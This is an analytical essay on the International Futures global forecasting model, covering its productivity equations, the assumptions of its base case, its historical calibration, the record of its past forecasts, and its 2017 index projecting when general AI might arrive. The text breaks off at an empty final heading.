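# The International Futures global model: its accuracy, its assumptions and its limits as a guide to AI

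## How the model makes a forecast and what its base case assumes

International Futures (IFs) is a free computer model of the world. It covers 188 countries and links their populations, economies, schools, health, farming, energy and governments. It projects them one year at a time to 2100. Barry Hughes, of the University of Denver, wrote the first versions in the late 1970s, after working with the early world models of the Club of Rome, the group that made *The Limits to Growth* famous. The university's Pardee Institute for International Futures, formerly the Pardee Center, now maintains the model.

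The model began as a teaching aid for university students, and governments started using it later. *International Futures (IFs) and integrated, long-term forecasting of global transformations* (Hughes, 2016) reports that the US National Intelligence Council used IFs for three of its Global Trends reports to the president. It also lists the UN's environment and development programmes, the European Commission, the World Bank and Peru's national planning centre among the model's users.

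Its makers call IFs a thinking tool. In *Forecasting Long-Term Global Change*, Hughes (2009) told users to treat the model's forecasts as "highly contingent scenarios, not as predictions", and the Pardee Center's *IFs Methodology and Development* (2026) repeats that IFs "does not predict a single future". A scenario here is a run of the model with a chosen set of changed inputs. The base case, which the Institute now calls the Current Path, is the central forecast, and users compare every scenario with it. Neither disclaimer specifies what the base case assumes.

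### One simulated year

Before it can simulate the first year, the model needs a starting value for every variable in every country, and some are missing from the historical record. Software called the data preprocessor reads the raw series (now more than 5,000), reconciles contradictory figures and estimates the missing ones. *Assessing the Credibility of Forecasts Using International Futures (IFs)*, a 2006 paper by Hughes that US intelligence paid for, describes this work and reports large numbers of data problems even for the year 2000. The model's current starting year is 2022.

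Each submodel then computes its values for the year. The population model ages everyone by one year, adds births and subtracts deaths, which determines the potential workforce. The education model moves pupils up a grade. The economic model calculates output from labour, capital and productivity, and part of that output becomes government revenue, which pays for schools, clinics, roads and armies. Separate energy and agriculture models work in barrels and tonnes. By default, their results are converted into money and replace the economic model's figures for those two sectors.

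The results feed into the other submodels, some in the same year and some a year later. For instance, the model calculates trade after production, so this year's trade affects next year's productivity. Supply and demand need not balance in any one year. When goods go unsold, inventories grow, prices fall, and production adjusts over the following years. Each year starts with the population, machinery, debts, fuel reserves and atmospheric carbon carried over from the year before.

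Households, firms and governments in IFs respond to present and past conditions and form no expectations about the future, although some formulas steer towards a target, such as a desired level of inventories. The *Model Documentation* of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), a body of research groups that build models of this kind, classes IFs as "myopic". A simulated firm cannot put off buying machines in 2030 in anticipation of better ones in 2035, and investors cannot invest heavily in a technology before it arrives. A user who wants such behaviour has to enter it by hand, as an intervention.

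### Where economic growth comes from

Income affects almost everything else in IFs, from fertility to energy demand, so the growth mechanism deserves the closest look. The model's documentation, the Pardee Center's *Economics*, describes a standard Cobb-Douglas production function. For each of six sectors (agriculture, raw materials, energy, manufactures, services, and information and communications technology) it has this form:

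output = c × A × u × K^α × L^(1−α)

Output here means value added, and the sum over the sectors is GDP. K is capital and L is labour. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The term u is the share of capacity in use, and c is a constant that makes the first year agree with the data. A is multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, which economists use as their measure of technical progress. It compounds from year to year at a rate with several parts:

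growth of A = leader rate + catch-up premium + adjustments for four kinds of "capital" + corrections + any intervention

The leader rate is exogenous, meaning that the model's makers or users set it, whereas the model calculates endogenous values itself. The leader is the United States by default. Hughes and Narayan (2021), in *Enhancing integrated analysis of national and global goal pursuit by endogenizing economic productivity*, put the base-case rate at about 1% a year, with some variation by sector, which is close to the American average of 1.1% between 1960 and 2014. The leader's information and communications sector has its own rate, which gradually moves towards the rate for services, so computing's initial difference fades during the run.

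The model adds a catch-up premium for other countries. Copying is easier than inventing, but the poorest countries are less able to copy and the richest have little left to copy. In the 2021 version, low-income countries gained about one extra percentage point a year and lower-middle-income countries two to three, and the premium shrank toward the top of the income range. The project once wrote this hump shape into the code. It now calculates the average premium in each of the World Bank's four income groups from recent data and draws a line through the four points. The base case's century of convergence therefore depends on a pattern that began around 2000. Hughes and Narayan found the opposite pattern in data for 1960 and 1970, when richer countries were pulling away.

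The model's drivers of productivity growth include education, health, governance and infrastructure. For most drivers, the model sets an expected value based on a country's income per head, and only the gap between the actual and expected values changes productivity growth. If a country's adults average one more year of schooling than is typical at its income, productivity grows 0.2 percentage points faster each year. Expected schooling rises with income, so a country's productivity growth can fall while its schooling improves, if schooling rises more slowly than the expected level. The model represents health by stunting and disability, governance by corruption and government effectiveness, and infrastructure by an index of roads, power, water and sanitation. Research spending, trade and science degrees form a further group of drivers, called knowledge capital.

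Hughes and his colleagues wanted a model that responds to many policies, so they chose this long list over a short one that they could have estimated more carefully. The estimates are statistically less certain as a result. When Hughes and Narayan followed countries through time, they found very poor relationships between the drivers and productivity, often with the wrong sign. They instead compared countries at a single date, then adjusted the weights in light of other research and their own judgement. Using a single date was reasonable because measured productivity swings sharply from year to year. Still, comparing a well-schooled country with a badly schooled one in 2015 gives only indirect evidence of how productivity changes when a country expands its schooling.

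The corrections tie each country's first simulated year to its growth over a recent period of about 20 years, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. According to *The Production Function*, in the Pardee Center's help system, the country correction then fades to zero. This slows growth in countries that have had an unusual burst, such as China, and speeds it up in those coming out of an unusual slump.

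A simplified example shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed leader rate. If labour and capital stay fixed and only productivity grows, 40 years of growth at 1% a year raises output to 1.49 times its starting level (1.01^40). Growth at 2% raises it to 2.21 times (1.02^40), which is 48% more. Over the period from 2022 to 2100, the faster path ends at more than double the slower one. The gap would probably be wider in the full model, since extra output funds extra investment. Other countries would be affected as well as America, because their growth rates all contain the leader rate.

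Nothing inside the model changes the leader rate, which the other 187 countries inherit. If the United States doubled its research spending in a run, American productivity would grow faster through the knowledge term, but the leader rate would stay the same. A user has to enter any faster progress at the frontier, whether from AI or anything else, much as the project entered productivity values by hand when it ran the model for the period 1960 to 2000.

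In the 2016 overview, Hughes counted technological advance and the drivers of productivity among the model's main uncertainties, and wrote that models including IFs "have not done a very good job" of forecasting technology. He compared the model with a 2013 study by the McKinsey Global Institute, which valued twelve disruptive technologies, including the automation of knowledge work and advanced robotics, at $13 trillion to $35 trillion a year by 2025. The IFs forecast of world GDP for that year was about $115 trillion, so the twelve would have been worth between 11% and 30% of it (though McKinsey also counted benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out). IFs cannot represent technologies one by one, so the project instead forecast the spread of mobile phones and broadband and used that as an input to productivity.

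### What the base case assumes

The Pardee Center describes the base case as a world that goes on changing in line with current expectations, with no paradigm shift, major policy change or high-impact surprise. The model recalculates births, schooling and output every year instead of extending past trends, so a trend can reverse. In the 2006 version, world population rose, peaked and began to fall, though no one had set that path in advance. The base case does assume that the relationships in the model stay the same and that no shock comes from outside them.

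The model also assumes limits to some kinds of growth. Calories per person level off, probably near or below what people in the richest countries eat. The reference point was the United States, at just under 3,800 a day. Life expectancy levels off too. In the 2016 version, the world average rises from just over 70 years in 2010 to nearly 85 in 2100, a path Hughes called rather conservative.

The base case puts no ceiling on income. In the 2006 version, income per head in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from about $23,000 in 2000 to nearly $160,000 in 2100, after adjusting for prices. This sevenfold rise implies growth of about 2% a year. Hughes expected some readers to find it a logical extension of the past and others to find it environmentally impossible. He added that the base case had no forces to "bend the curve", and that many analysts would want some. Neither group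 of readers was asking whether growth might be much faster than 2%.

### Three standards for a base case

In the same paper, Hughes said that a base case should extend history smoothly and behave reasonably as variables near obvious limits. It should also resemble other forecasts, especially respected ones, unless there is a sound explanation for the difference.

The model meets the standard of smoothness easily, perhaps too easily. Its forecast of China's population growth is far steadier than the record from 1960 to 2000 because, as Hughes explained, it contains no shock like the Great Leap Forward. Productivity growth has also been uneven. It declined in high-income countries from at least 1970 until the early 1980s, and elsewhere until the early 1990s. A smooth forecast continues the average of that history but leaves out the shocks. Smoothness is a useful check for programming errors,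 which Hughes says cause most surprising results in models like this one. But it is weak evidence about the coming century, since the standard favours runs without major disruptions.

The model's behaviour near a limit is a fair test of it when everyone agrees on the limit, as with calories. Life expectancy is harder to test because forecasters disagreed about its limit when Hughes wrote. Some saw a biological ceiling at about 85 to 90 years for a whole population, while others expected life expectancy to rise past it. The base case assumes that life expectancy will level off, because the record of the rich countries appears to show this. Income has no agreed limit to test against.

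The remaining way to check the model is to compare it with other forecasts. Hughes (2004), in *The Base Case of International Futures (IFs)*, did this for the National Intelligence Council's Project 2020, and in 2006 he reported that the model's population path closely resembled those of the United Nations and the US Census Bureau. The most informative comparison is for productivity. Climate researchers share five storylines about the century, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which the OECD has quantified. Hughes and Narayan plotted the IFs base case against the OECD's middle-of-the-road pathway, and the two lines for world productivity nearly overlap.

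The agreement between the IFs and OECD forecasts was not guaranteed. IFs links productivity to 16 variables, most of which depend in turn on growth, and this feedback could have produced a different result. But the two models share their foundations. Both use a Cobb-Douglas function and assume that poorer countries converge on a frontier, and Hughes and Narayan note that their rates of advance and catch-up are "not very different" from those assumed for the pathways. The extra drivers in IFs affect productivity only when they depart from what is normal for a country's income, so their effects should largely cancel out across the world. The global forecast then depends mainly on the leader's rate of advance and the catch-up curve, which are roughly what the OECD model uses too. If frontier productivity grew at 3%, both forecasts would be wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

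Hughes answers the charge of following the herd with his third standard, which lets modellers depart from other forecasts if they can explain why. In his 2016 base case, for example, new renewables such as wind and solar grow by 13% a year from 2010 to 2040, which he conceded was more optimistic than most other forecasts. In the baselines of the Global Energy Assessment, an international study from 2012, all non-fossil sources supply only 20% to 25% of the world's energy in 2100. Partly because of this optimism about renewables, the higher IFs forecasts of atmospheric carbon dioxide tend to be below those of many comparable models. Hughes's explanation, which readers can check, was that 13% was much slower than the growth of recent years. The standard still leaves modellers to judge their own exceptions. Hughes accepted this in 2006, when he wrote that a model's results represent "the voice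 of the modeler" and not that of some objective, independent machine.

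## How well the model has matched events

There are two ways to test IFs against events. One is to start the model in a past year and compare its results with history, and the other is to check an old forecast once its dates have passed. Comparing IFs with other forecasts shows only whether forecasters agree. Hughes compared the model's results with history in his 2006 paper on its credibility, which is still the fullest published test. Nobody seems to have checked its old forecasts systematically, but the base cases of 2004 and 2006 are now old enough for a rough check.

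### The run from 1960 to 2000

Hughes loaded the model with data for 1960, ran it forward to 2000 and plotted the results against the historical record. Some modellers reset their starting values every year in tests like this, so their models only forecast one year ahead. Hughes let the errors build up for 40 years, which is a much harder test. But he entered some events by hand, because a run that began in 1960 could not have predicted the Middle Eastern war of 1973 and the oil embargo that followed, or China's decision to limit births.

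Hughes used the same 40 years of history to adjust the model and to judge it. He considered holding back part of the record for testing, as forecasters often do, but decided against it because he thought a model that runs to 2100 needs the longest possible record for calibration. He started with population and the economy, moved on to the other submodels, and then went back for a second and third pass. His main aim was to match total population and GDP growth for the world and the largest countries.

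Hughes judged the fit by eye. The paper contains dozens of graphs, each with a forecast line and a data line, but doesn't give the average error, and he wrote that the desired fit to history is subjective. He was also assessing his own model, and US intelligence funded the paper.

The data for 1960 were a serious problem. Many of the 182 countries the model then covered did not exist in 1960, and the project sometimes estimated their figures by dividing the totals of states that later broke apart, such as the Soviet Union. It had almost no 1960 data on what industries bought from one another. For deaths after infancy, the run started with rates from about 1990. Bad starting data can make a model look less accurate than it is. But where the project filled gaps by working backwards from later figures, the run started with some information about the years it was simulating.

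### What Hughes entered by hand

The interventions are short lines in a text file that comes with the model. This one sets the leader country's productivity growth in manufacturing:

`MFPLEADR,4,.0242:8,.0146:6,.0015:24,.0116:100`

The first item names the variable, and the 4 stands for manufacturing. The rest is a timetable starting in 1960, and the number after each colon is how many years a value lasts. Productivity grows by 2.42% a year for eight years, 1.46% for six, 0.15% for 24, and 1.16% after that. Energy, raw materials and services have the same timetable. The growth rate for agriculture stays at 1.5%, while the rate for information and communications technology rises from 3% to 10%. In other lines, an @ sign makes the model move gradually to a new value over a given number of years.

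Hughes took these rates from American productivity data, which already included the slowdown of the 1970s. The historical run therefore doesn't test whether IFs can forecast technical progress at the frontier. With these rates, manufacturing productivity in the leader country rises by about 40% between 1960 and 2000. If the first rate had lasted all 40 years, productivity would have risen by 160%. A forecaster in the late 1960s who expected that first rate to continue would have been badly wrong about the whole world, since every other country's growth builds on the leader's.

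Hughes also had to adjust the population model. For China, he entered a multiplier that cut the number of children per woman by 10% over nine years and by 40% after another five, to represent the country's birth policies. The United States also needed a 40% cut, over 15 years, although it had no such policy. Hughes explained that the run began during the baby boom, when births were unusually high, and that changes in women's roles then brought them down quickly. In North Africa and the Middle East he had to raise births by as much as 50%, which he attributed to culture and oil-funded welfare systems. He also added worldwide downward trends in births and deaths, with an extra reduction in deaths for developing countries. The migration figures came directly from the United Nations.

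Only some of these changes resulted from decisions that no model could have foreseen. The end of the American baby boom, for example, is a change one would want a population model to forecast.

For the economy, Hughes first entered policy changes. Trade barriers fall after 1980, economic freedom rises in some regions and falls in others, and a multiplier on Chinese investment reaches 2.6 by 2000. The model's GDP still did not match the historical record, so he adjusted productivity growth directly. From about 1980, India gains three percentage points a year and China one and a half. Sub-Saharan Africa and Mexico lose two points, Brazil three and the Caribbean four. Japan loses one and a half points from about 1990. The former Soviet Union loses ten points a year for eight years from about 1990, and without that cut nothing in the model would have produced a collapse like the post-Soviet one.

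Hughes called these the most "ad hoc" of his corrections to the economic model. For most of the 1980s and 1990s the leader's rate in most sectors was 0.15% a year, so a correction of two or three percentage points was more than ten times the frontier growth that the model was passing on to these countries. Hughes did not know why the corrections were needed. He suggested that the African one might stand for geography or poor government, depending on which analyst one asks.

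Hughes gave the energy model export limits for several oil producers and a price premium from 1973 to 1982 to represent the oil shocks. He also slowed the growth of energy demand relative to GDP in the later part of the run. The paper still has his bracketed notes to himself, including one that Iran and possibly Iraq should have export limits too. He halved American military spending over the 40 years and raised China's research spending, with the comment "speculative without data to support" in the file.

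### How close the run came

| Area | The run compared with the data, according to Hughes |
|---|---|
| Population | Good, after the changes to births, deaths and migration |
| Infant mortality | Captures much of the fall but underestimates it |
| GDP | Reasonable on the whole, after all the corrections |
| Exports as a share of GDP | Grow quite a bit more slowly than in reality |
| Food | Captures most of the pattern without interventions |
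| Energy | Not especially good, despite many interventions |
| Land use | Larger gaps than in most other areas, partly from poor data |
| Extreme poverty | Starting rates almost certainly too low |
| Democracy | Quite good, but "deceiving" |

Food is probably the most encouraging result, because Hughes made no changes to that part of the model. But the food results still relied on population and income figures he had corrected, and diets change slowly. Population also changes slowly, because most people alive in one year are still alive the next, and birth and death rates usually move gradually. Even a simple model should therefore match it fairly well.

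The result for democracy is less impressive than it looks, because the pattern was written into the model. The forecast follows the world's retreat from democracy in the 1960s and 1970s and its later recovery, and it even captures India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. Hughes had entered no interventions, but the project had coded a "democratic wave" for this period, with 20 years of decline before a new rise. It based the wave on the work of the political scientist Samuel Huntington and others, and Huntington had identified it by looking back at the same events. Hughes also acknowledged that the forecast for economic freedom fits well for a similar reason, because he had set much of the path by hand.

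He sometimes sided with the model run when it disagreed with the data. He wrote that the records for Brazil's forests were clearly bad and that the model's version might be quite reasonable. He also found it hard to believe that India's forests had grown, as the data suggested. He may have been right both times, but he had no rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a mismatch counted against the model or the data.

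Hughes concluded that a modeller who adds known human actions can calibrate the model fairly well to a 40-year period, and that this gives it "some basic credibility". That limited claim seems right, because hundreds of linked equations stayed stable for four decades and produced recognisable results from poor starting data. A model with serious structural faults might have shown food supplies or population falling to zero by 1985.

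But reproducing history is much easier than foreseeing it. Nobody in 1960 had a list of the next 40 years' shocks, and the paper has no run without the interventions, so readers cannot tell how far off the model would have been without them. Hughes wrote in the same paper that modellers can find equations to fit essentially any historical series, and he preferred to call what he had done "calibration". He also expected any 40-year forecast to contain some very mistaken results.

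The interventions are a useful record of how far events departed from the model. Over 40 years, frontier productivity growth in most sectors fell to a sixteenth of its starting rate, fertility in two of the largest countries dropped 40% below the model's calculation, and a superpower's economy collapsed. The base case for the next 40 years includes nothing equivalent to any of these changes.

### Old forecasts and what happened

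The 2004 and 2006 papers contain base-case forecasts for years that have now passed. Hughes described any single scenario as extremely improbable, so a few misses do not discredit the model, but they show where its base case tends to go wrong.

In the 2006 base case, world economic growth falls gradually to about 3% a year by 2020. That was close to the World Bank's figures for the five years before the pandemic, which were mostly between 2.5% and 3.5%. The Hughes paper of 2004 gives a forecast of 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2025, adjusted for price differences between countries. Growth over that period averaged about 3.5% by the International Monetary Fund's measure, even with the financial crisis and the pandemic. Over 25 years, that difference makes the world economy about a fifth larger than forecast.

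Hughes was deliberately cautious, giving less weight to the strong growth of the late 1990s than some other forecasters did. Shell's energy analysts, who assumed 3.2% growth, came closer. Much of the gap came from China. The base case had China's economy growing at around 7% a year at first and then slowing, in line with what the Nobel laureate Lawrence Klein expected at the time, but growth averaged about 11% a year from 2004 to 2010.

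The forecast for inequality between countries has done better. In the 2004 base case, average income in the OECD falls from nearly eight times that of the rest of the world to a little under three times by 2100. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) estimates that poorer economies closed their income gap by 0.62% a year between 2000 and 2019, reversing the pattern of the previous two decades. At that rate, which by the usual definition applies to the logarithm of income, an eightfold gap would shrink to about threefold in a century. The comparison is loose because the estimate is for individual countries and Hughes compared two large blocs. But he made his forecast when there was very little evidence of convergence to copy, and he rejected the much faster convergence in the climate scenarios of the day.

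The 2006 base case projected that 785 million people, or 11% of the world, would be living on less than $1 a day in 2015. The World Bank later estimated 736 million for that year, or 10%. The two figures are close but not directly comparable, because the Bank had meanwhile moved its poverty line to $1.25 and then to $1.90, using new surveys of prices. These revisions changed its estimates for past years too. A proper check would have to recalculate the forecast with the new line.

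In 2004 Hughes claimed that IFs had anticipated the worldwide fall in birth rates better than the United Nations. His evidence was that the UN had since 1994 lowered its forecast of world population in 2050 from 9.8 billion to 8.9 billion. But the UN has raised its forecast again, to about 9.7 billion as of 2024, well above the roughly 9 billion in the 2004 IFs base case. Which forecast is more accurate will not be known until the middle of the century.

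The model's AIDS forecast relied on specialist figures that proved too high. Hughes explained that he tuned parts of the base case to resemble experts' forecasts, and for AIDS he used UN data and assumptions up to about 2020. The UN expected some 46 million deaths in the worst-affected countries between 2000 and 2010 alone. Its AIDS programme now estimates that the entire epidemic had killed about 44 million people by the end of 2024. Cheap antiretroviral drugs reached far more people than the forecasters had assumed. Hughes's own judgement was better than the figures he borrowed, since he expected infections to fall faster after 2020 than the UN did.

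The model's clearest miss was in politics. It ties democracy to income and education, and the wave in the historical run does not continue after 2000, so both base cases show steady progress towards democracy. Freedom House, the American organisation whose ratings Hughes used, recorded more countries losing freedom than gaining it in every year from 2006 to 2024. The 2004 base case implied that China would move from "Not Free" to "Partly Free" by about 2015, but its rating that year was the same as in 2004, and it remains "Not Free". China's income had grown faster than Hughes forecast, so according to the model the change should have come early. Hughes had warned that reality could be very different from this "crude contemporary look ahead".

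The forecasts for technology were mostly too slow. Hughes called his forecast of internet use "perhaps somewhat optimistic", yet his graph never goes above 70% of the world's population, even by 2100. More than two-thirds of people were online by 2024. He assumed that the cost of renewable energy other than hydropower would fall by 1% a year, and called this possibly conservative. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants became 85% cheaper between 2010 and 2020. He also expected the OPEC countries' share of oil production to rise steadily, but it fell, largely because American companies found ways to extract oil from shale. Hughes reported in 2016 that the project had since added shale and similar sources to the model.

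The model overestimated how quickly democracy would advance and underestimated how quickly solar power would grow. These errors have more to do with changes that do not follow from a country's income, such as a political reversal or a sudden fall in the cost of a technology, than with a bias in one direction.

### Tests by other people

This is a small selection from thousands of forecasts, and a different selection could make the model look better or worse. A fair audit would choose the variables in advance, use the forecasts exactly as published, and compare their errors with those of a simple rule, such as continuing the previous decade's trend. Something close to this exists for energy forecasting. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes a 2025 study by Lopez and colleagues that compared the International Energy Agency's scenarios with what happened between 1993 and 2022. The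 comparison was possible even though the Agency, like the International Futures project, says its scenarios are not predictions.

There are few independent tests of IFs, and there appears to be no similar audit of its forecasts. The Pardee Center cites peer-reviewed studies as evidence that outsiders test the model, but its examples mostly apply IFs to questions about climate, poverty or geopolitics, and it gives no error rates. It also quotes a former president of Peru's planning centre, who recalls that IFs beat every other model they analysed by a wide margin. They were choosing a planning tool, and the quotation includes no accuracy figures.

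The most thorough outside review Hughes described took place during the UN environment programme's fourth *Global Environment Outlook*. Over two years, modellers from other projects and seven regional teams examined three rounds of IFs forecasts, and Hughes called their comments invaluable. The reviewers could object to a forecast that looked wrong for their region but could not yet check it against events.

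Users can repeat the historical comparison themselves. The Pardee Center's *Validation*, a page in the model's help system, explains how to open the 1960–2000 run, choose a country and plot the forecast beside the data, with Kenya's GDP as the example. Users again judge the fit by eye, over the same 40 years that Hughes used for calibration.

A test on later data would be more informative, but it would need an old copy of the model because the base case changes with every release. The 2006 paper used version 5.26, which starts in 2000. Anyone who still has that version could compare its forecasts with more than 20 years of events its makers had not seen.

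## How the model handles uncertainty, and its 2017 forecast of AI

An IFs forecast can go wrong in three ways. A parameter in an equation may be wrong, such as the effect of a year's schooling on productivity. An equation may be mistaken or missing. Or something may happen that no equation covers, such as a pandemic. For the first problem, users can change almost any parameter. For the second, they can switch off some of the links between submodels. For the third, they can enter a shock by hand, as Hughes did for the oil embargo in his run from 1960. Most scenarios combine several of these changes.

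An IFs run shows what follows in the model if a scenario's changes occur, but it assigns no probability to the scenario. Hughes (2001), in *Choices in the face of uncertainty*, called scenarios "if–then" statements, which is where the acronym IFs comes from. He argued that because people have to choose policies without knowing the future, they should ask where present changes are leading, what future they would prefer, and how much they can do to bring it about.

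### Why world models disagree

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of assumptions. Hughes (1985), in *World Models*, ran an early version of IFs eight times with different settings, each run covering 1980 to 2025. World output in 2025 ranged from $10.4 trillion to $61.2 trillion in 1980 dollars, with $33.8 trillion in the reference run. More than two billion people starve in the gloomiest run, and nobody does in six of the others. Population was much less sensitive to the settings. In seven of the eight runs it was between 7.9 and 8.2 billion in 2025, and the actual figure that year was about 8.2 billion.

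Hughes chose the settings to imitate other world models, because he wanted to know why their forecasts differed so much. The model behind *The Limits to Growth* predicted collapse. One from the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina predicted that poor countries could meet their basic needs if they shared income more equally. Hughes concluded that the forecasts differed because modellers, where the evidence was thin, picked equations and numbers that suited their views of the world. Doubling crop yields took six times as much fertiliser and other inputs in the *Limits* model, but only about one and a half times as much fertiliser in the Bariloche model. In a third model, which the economist Wassily Leontief built for the United Nations, running out of oil did not directly limit growth. That model forecast that the world would burn 5.2 times as much petroleum in 2000 as in 1970.

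The historical record could not show which model was right. The *Limits* model reproduced 1900 to 1970 and the Bariloche model reproduced 1960 to 1980, but their forecasts went in opposite directions. The equation linking pollution to life expectancy, for example, only mattered in a crisis that had not yet happened, so past data could not test it. Hughes noticed that modellers investigate results that surprise them and tend to correct them, so a model's results gradually move toward what its maker expects. He wrote that his own model, IFs, might exaggerate the benefits of cutting military spending, "perhaps because of author's bias".

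Some of the eight runs changed the model's structure as well as its numbers. To imitate Leontief, Hughes cut the links that let food and energy shortages slow the economy. This does test the model's structure, but users can only switch off links already in the model, so changing the settings can't reveal a process that IFs leaves out.

Equations that once worked can also stop working. In 2001 Hughes described "systemic shifts", in which the relationship between income and social conditions changes over time. For instance, people in a country today live much longer than people in an equally rich country did in 1900. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues retested a well-known model of political instability that other researchers had published in 2010 with very accurate results. Its accuracy peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years its makers had used to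 test it, and it did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and models of armed conflict and nonviolent protest had similar trouble.

Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Their co-author Jonathan Moyer now directs the Pardee Institute, so the IFs team knows this problem well. The instability model was separate from IFs and made a different kind of forecast. But it had passed a test on held-back data, a test Hughes chose not to attempt with IFs. It still lost accuracy within about a decade, while IFs applies its relationships for more than 70 years.

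### What scenarios are good for

In 2006 Hughes reported in detail on one policy scenario, which represented a package of policies that the European Commission favoured. Over 15 years, rich countries raise research spending by half and poorer ones double it. Trade barriers halve, spending on schools and health care rises, foreign aid grows, and carbon taxes reach $200 a ton in the OECD and $50 elsewhere. World income per head in 2050 is 27,300 euros, 38% higher than the base case figure of about 19,700.

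Hughes wrote that "there is no independent referent against which to judge these results". He pointed out that nobody would need the model if anyone knew what such policies would do. His remedy was to let experts examine the results and the equations.

Hughes's policy results seem to contain a mistake. Foreign aid, freer trade, health spending and a carbon tax each raise income in 2050 by 9% or 10% when applied alone, which would be a strange coincidence for four such different policies. In a companion table, the health policy leaves carbon emissions exactly at their base-case level, which is very unlikely in an economy 9% larger. Hughes most likely compared runs with slightly different starting assumptions. If the right baseline was about 21,600 euros, the package raises income by 26% instead of 38%. Careful reviewers could catch a mistake like this, but they could not tell whether 26% was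 right.

The editors of *Futures*, which published Hughes's 2001 article, make a broader criticism that applies to modelling in general. In a 2026 editorial, *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues argue that models represent existing knowledge, whereas surprises come from what people don't know. They add that most models need the world to stay stable, and that making models more elaborate doesn't fix this. They cite a two-parameter model that predicted flu outbreaks better than Google's far larger system.

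A model's forecast can also change the outcome. During the pandemic, governments imposed quarantines in response to projections of rapid spread, and the quarantines then stopped the projections from coming true. Private interests can use this effect too. According to the editorial, Britain's gas-boiler lobby used models to slow the adoption of heat pumps. In 2006, Hughes had listed self-denying prophecies among the reasons why nobody can fully validate a model of society.

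Derbyshire and colleagues also give the best defence of scenarios. They argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of the worth of a forecast meant to help people change the future. This fits Hughes's intention that people use IFs to compare choices. Comparison reduces some errors. If the leader country's productivity growth is wrong in both runs, much of the error cancels out when a user subtracts one run from the other. But the difference between the runs still depends on how the model responds to a policy, and the same equations produce that response. A government choosing between schools and roads needs those equations to be right even if it ignores the base case.

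### The pandemic as an added shock

When an event invalidates the base case, the project builds new scenarios, as it did for COVID-19. In *How many people is the COVID-19 pandemic pushing into poverty?*, Moyer, Verhagen and colleagues (2022) built eight scenarios after the pandemic had begun. One left out the pandemic, one added its effects on each country's economic growth, and six varied the assumptions about growth and inequality. The IFs base case keeps inequality within countries constant, so the team had to enter any change in inequality by hand.

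| Year | Extra people in extreme poverty, main COVID scenario | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73.9 million | 43.5 to 155.0 million |
| 2030 | 63.6 million | 9.8 to 167.2 million |
| 2050 | 57.1 million | 3.1 to 163.0 million |

The highest figure is about three and a half times the lowest in 2020, and more than 50 times the lowest by 2050. The gap shows how little anyone knew about the pandemic's long-term effects. But the range covers only the scenarios the team chose, so it doesn't give the probability that the true figure lies within it. To estimate that, the modellers would have to decide how likely each input value was, then run the model perhaps hundreds of times with values drawn at random.

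In 2006 Hughes mentioned another approach, a program called the Computer Assisted Reasoning System. It searches many combinations of assumptions for policies that work tolerably well in most of them, which avoids the need for a single best forecast. He thought this suited models of human behaviour, whose equations are always uncertain.

### How the AI index works

The project tried to forecast AI itself in 2017. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact*, by Scott, Solórzano and colleagues including Hughes and Moyer, added an index of AI progress to IFs. The team divided AI into six abilities and scored each for 2015 from 0 (no development) to 10 (complete development). No standard data existed, so they judged the scores themselves from test results, investment and research activity. Each ability's score then grows at its own estimated rate, which slows as the score approaches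 10.

| Ability | Score in 2015 | What a 10 means | Reaches about 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learns almost any task as well as a person, from much less data | No date given |
| Computer vision | 3 | Sees as well as a person and is hard to fool | Around 2040 |
| Language | 2 | Transcribes and translates with about 95% accuracy and discusses unfamiliar topics | Around 2050 |
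| Internet of Things (networked devices) | 2 | Smart cities are normal and privacy worries have eased | Around 2038 |
| Robotics | 1 or 2 | Does a wide range of tasks without preparation | Around 2050 |
| Reasoning | 1 | Matches people in reasoning, planning, language and vision | No date given |

The paper defines general AI as a machine that can do a range of tasks it has never seen or prepared for. In the model, it arrives when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five abilities reach 10. Machine IQ, a separate score, is then about 60, roughly that of a person with very low intelligence, and it rises towards 200 as reasoning rises to 10.

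In the base case, general AI appears between 2040 and 2050, and a machine of average human intelligence could appear between 2046 and 2050. Machine IQ reaches 144 by about 2056 and approaches 180, the paper's threshold for superintelligence, by 2090. In other runs of the model, doubling the pace brings general AI around 2030, and halving it delays general AI until about 2051.

### Problems inside the forecast

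The forecast dates are inconsistent with the paper's own rule that general AI requires scores of 10 in language and robotics. Neither score reaches 10 until around 2050, a decade after the first general AI appears. Elsewhere the paper says that general AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5, which would explain the date of 2040 but would make the other five scores irrelevant. The top of the scale is also inconsistent, because a reasoning score of 10 means both parity with humans and a machine IQ of 200, which is higher than almost anyone has ever scored.

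The slow scenario has a similar problem. It halves the pace of progress and puts general AI in 2051. A second version also halves the pace but leaves the final level unchanged, and it puts general AI in the mid-2060s. The later date fits the arithmetic better, since halving the pace should turn the 25 years from 2015 to 2040 into 50.

The starting scores matter more than these apparent slips in a working paper that its authors called a first attempt. Reasoning has to grow by about 6.6% a year on average to rise from 1 in 2015 to 5 in 2040. If it had started at 2 and grown at the same rate, it would have reached 5 around 2029. One point on a scale without units is well within the margin of error for this kind of judgement, and the paper gives robotics a 1 in some places and a 2 in others.

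The Internet of Things is an odd requirement for general AI because its score depends on privacy rules and sensors in roads as well as on what machines can do. If the requirement were applied strictly, a long political dispute over data could delay the forecast arrival of general AI indefinitely.

Scott and colleagues called their forecast "generally in line" with earlier surveys of AI researchers. In two of the surveys, the median dates for a 50% chance of general AI were 2040 and 2050, the same as the two ends of the IFs range. Scott and colleagues knew these results and set the growth rates themselves, so the agreement is not independent evidence for either method. The agreement is also weaker for superintelligence. Experts in one survey gave a 75% chance that it would follow general AI within 30 years, but it takes 40 to 50 years in the IFs base case.

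### The index and AI in 2026

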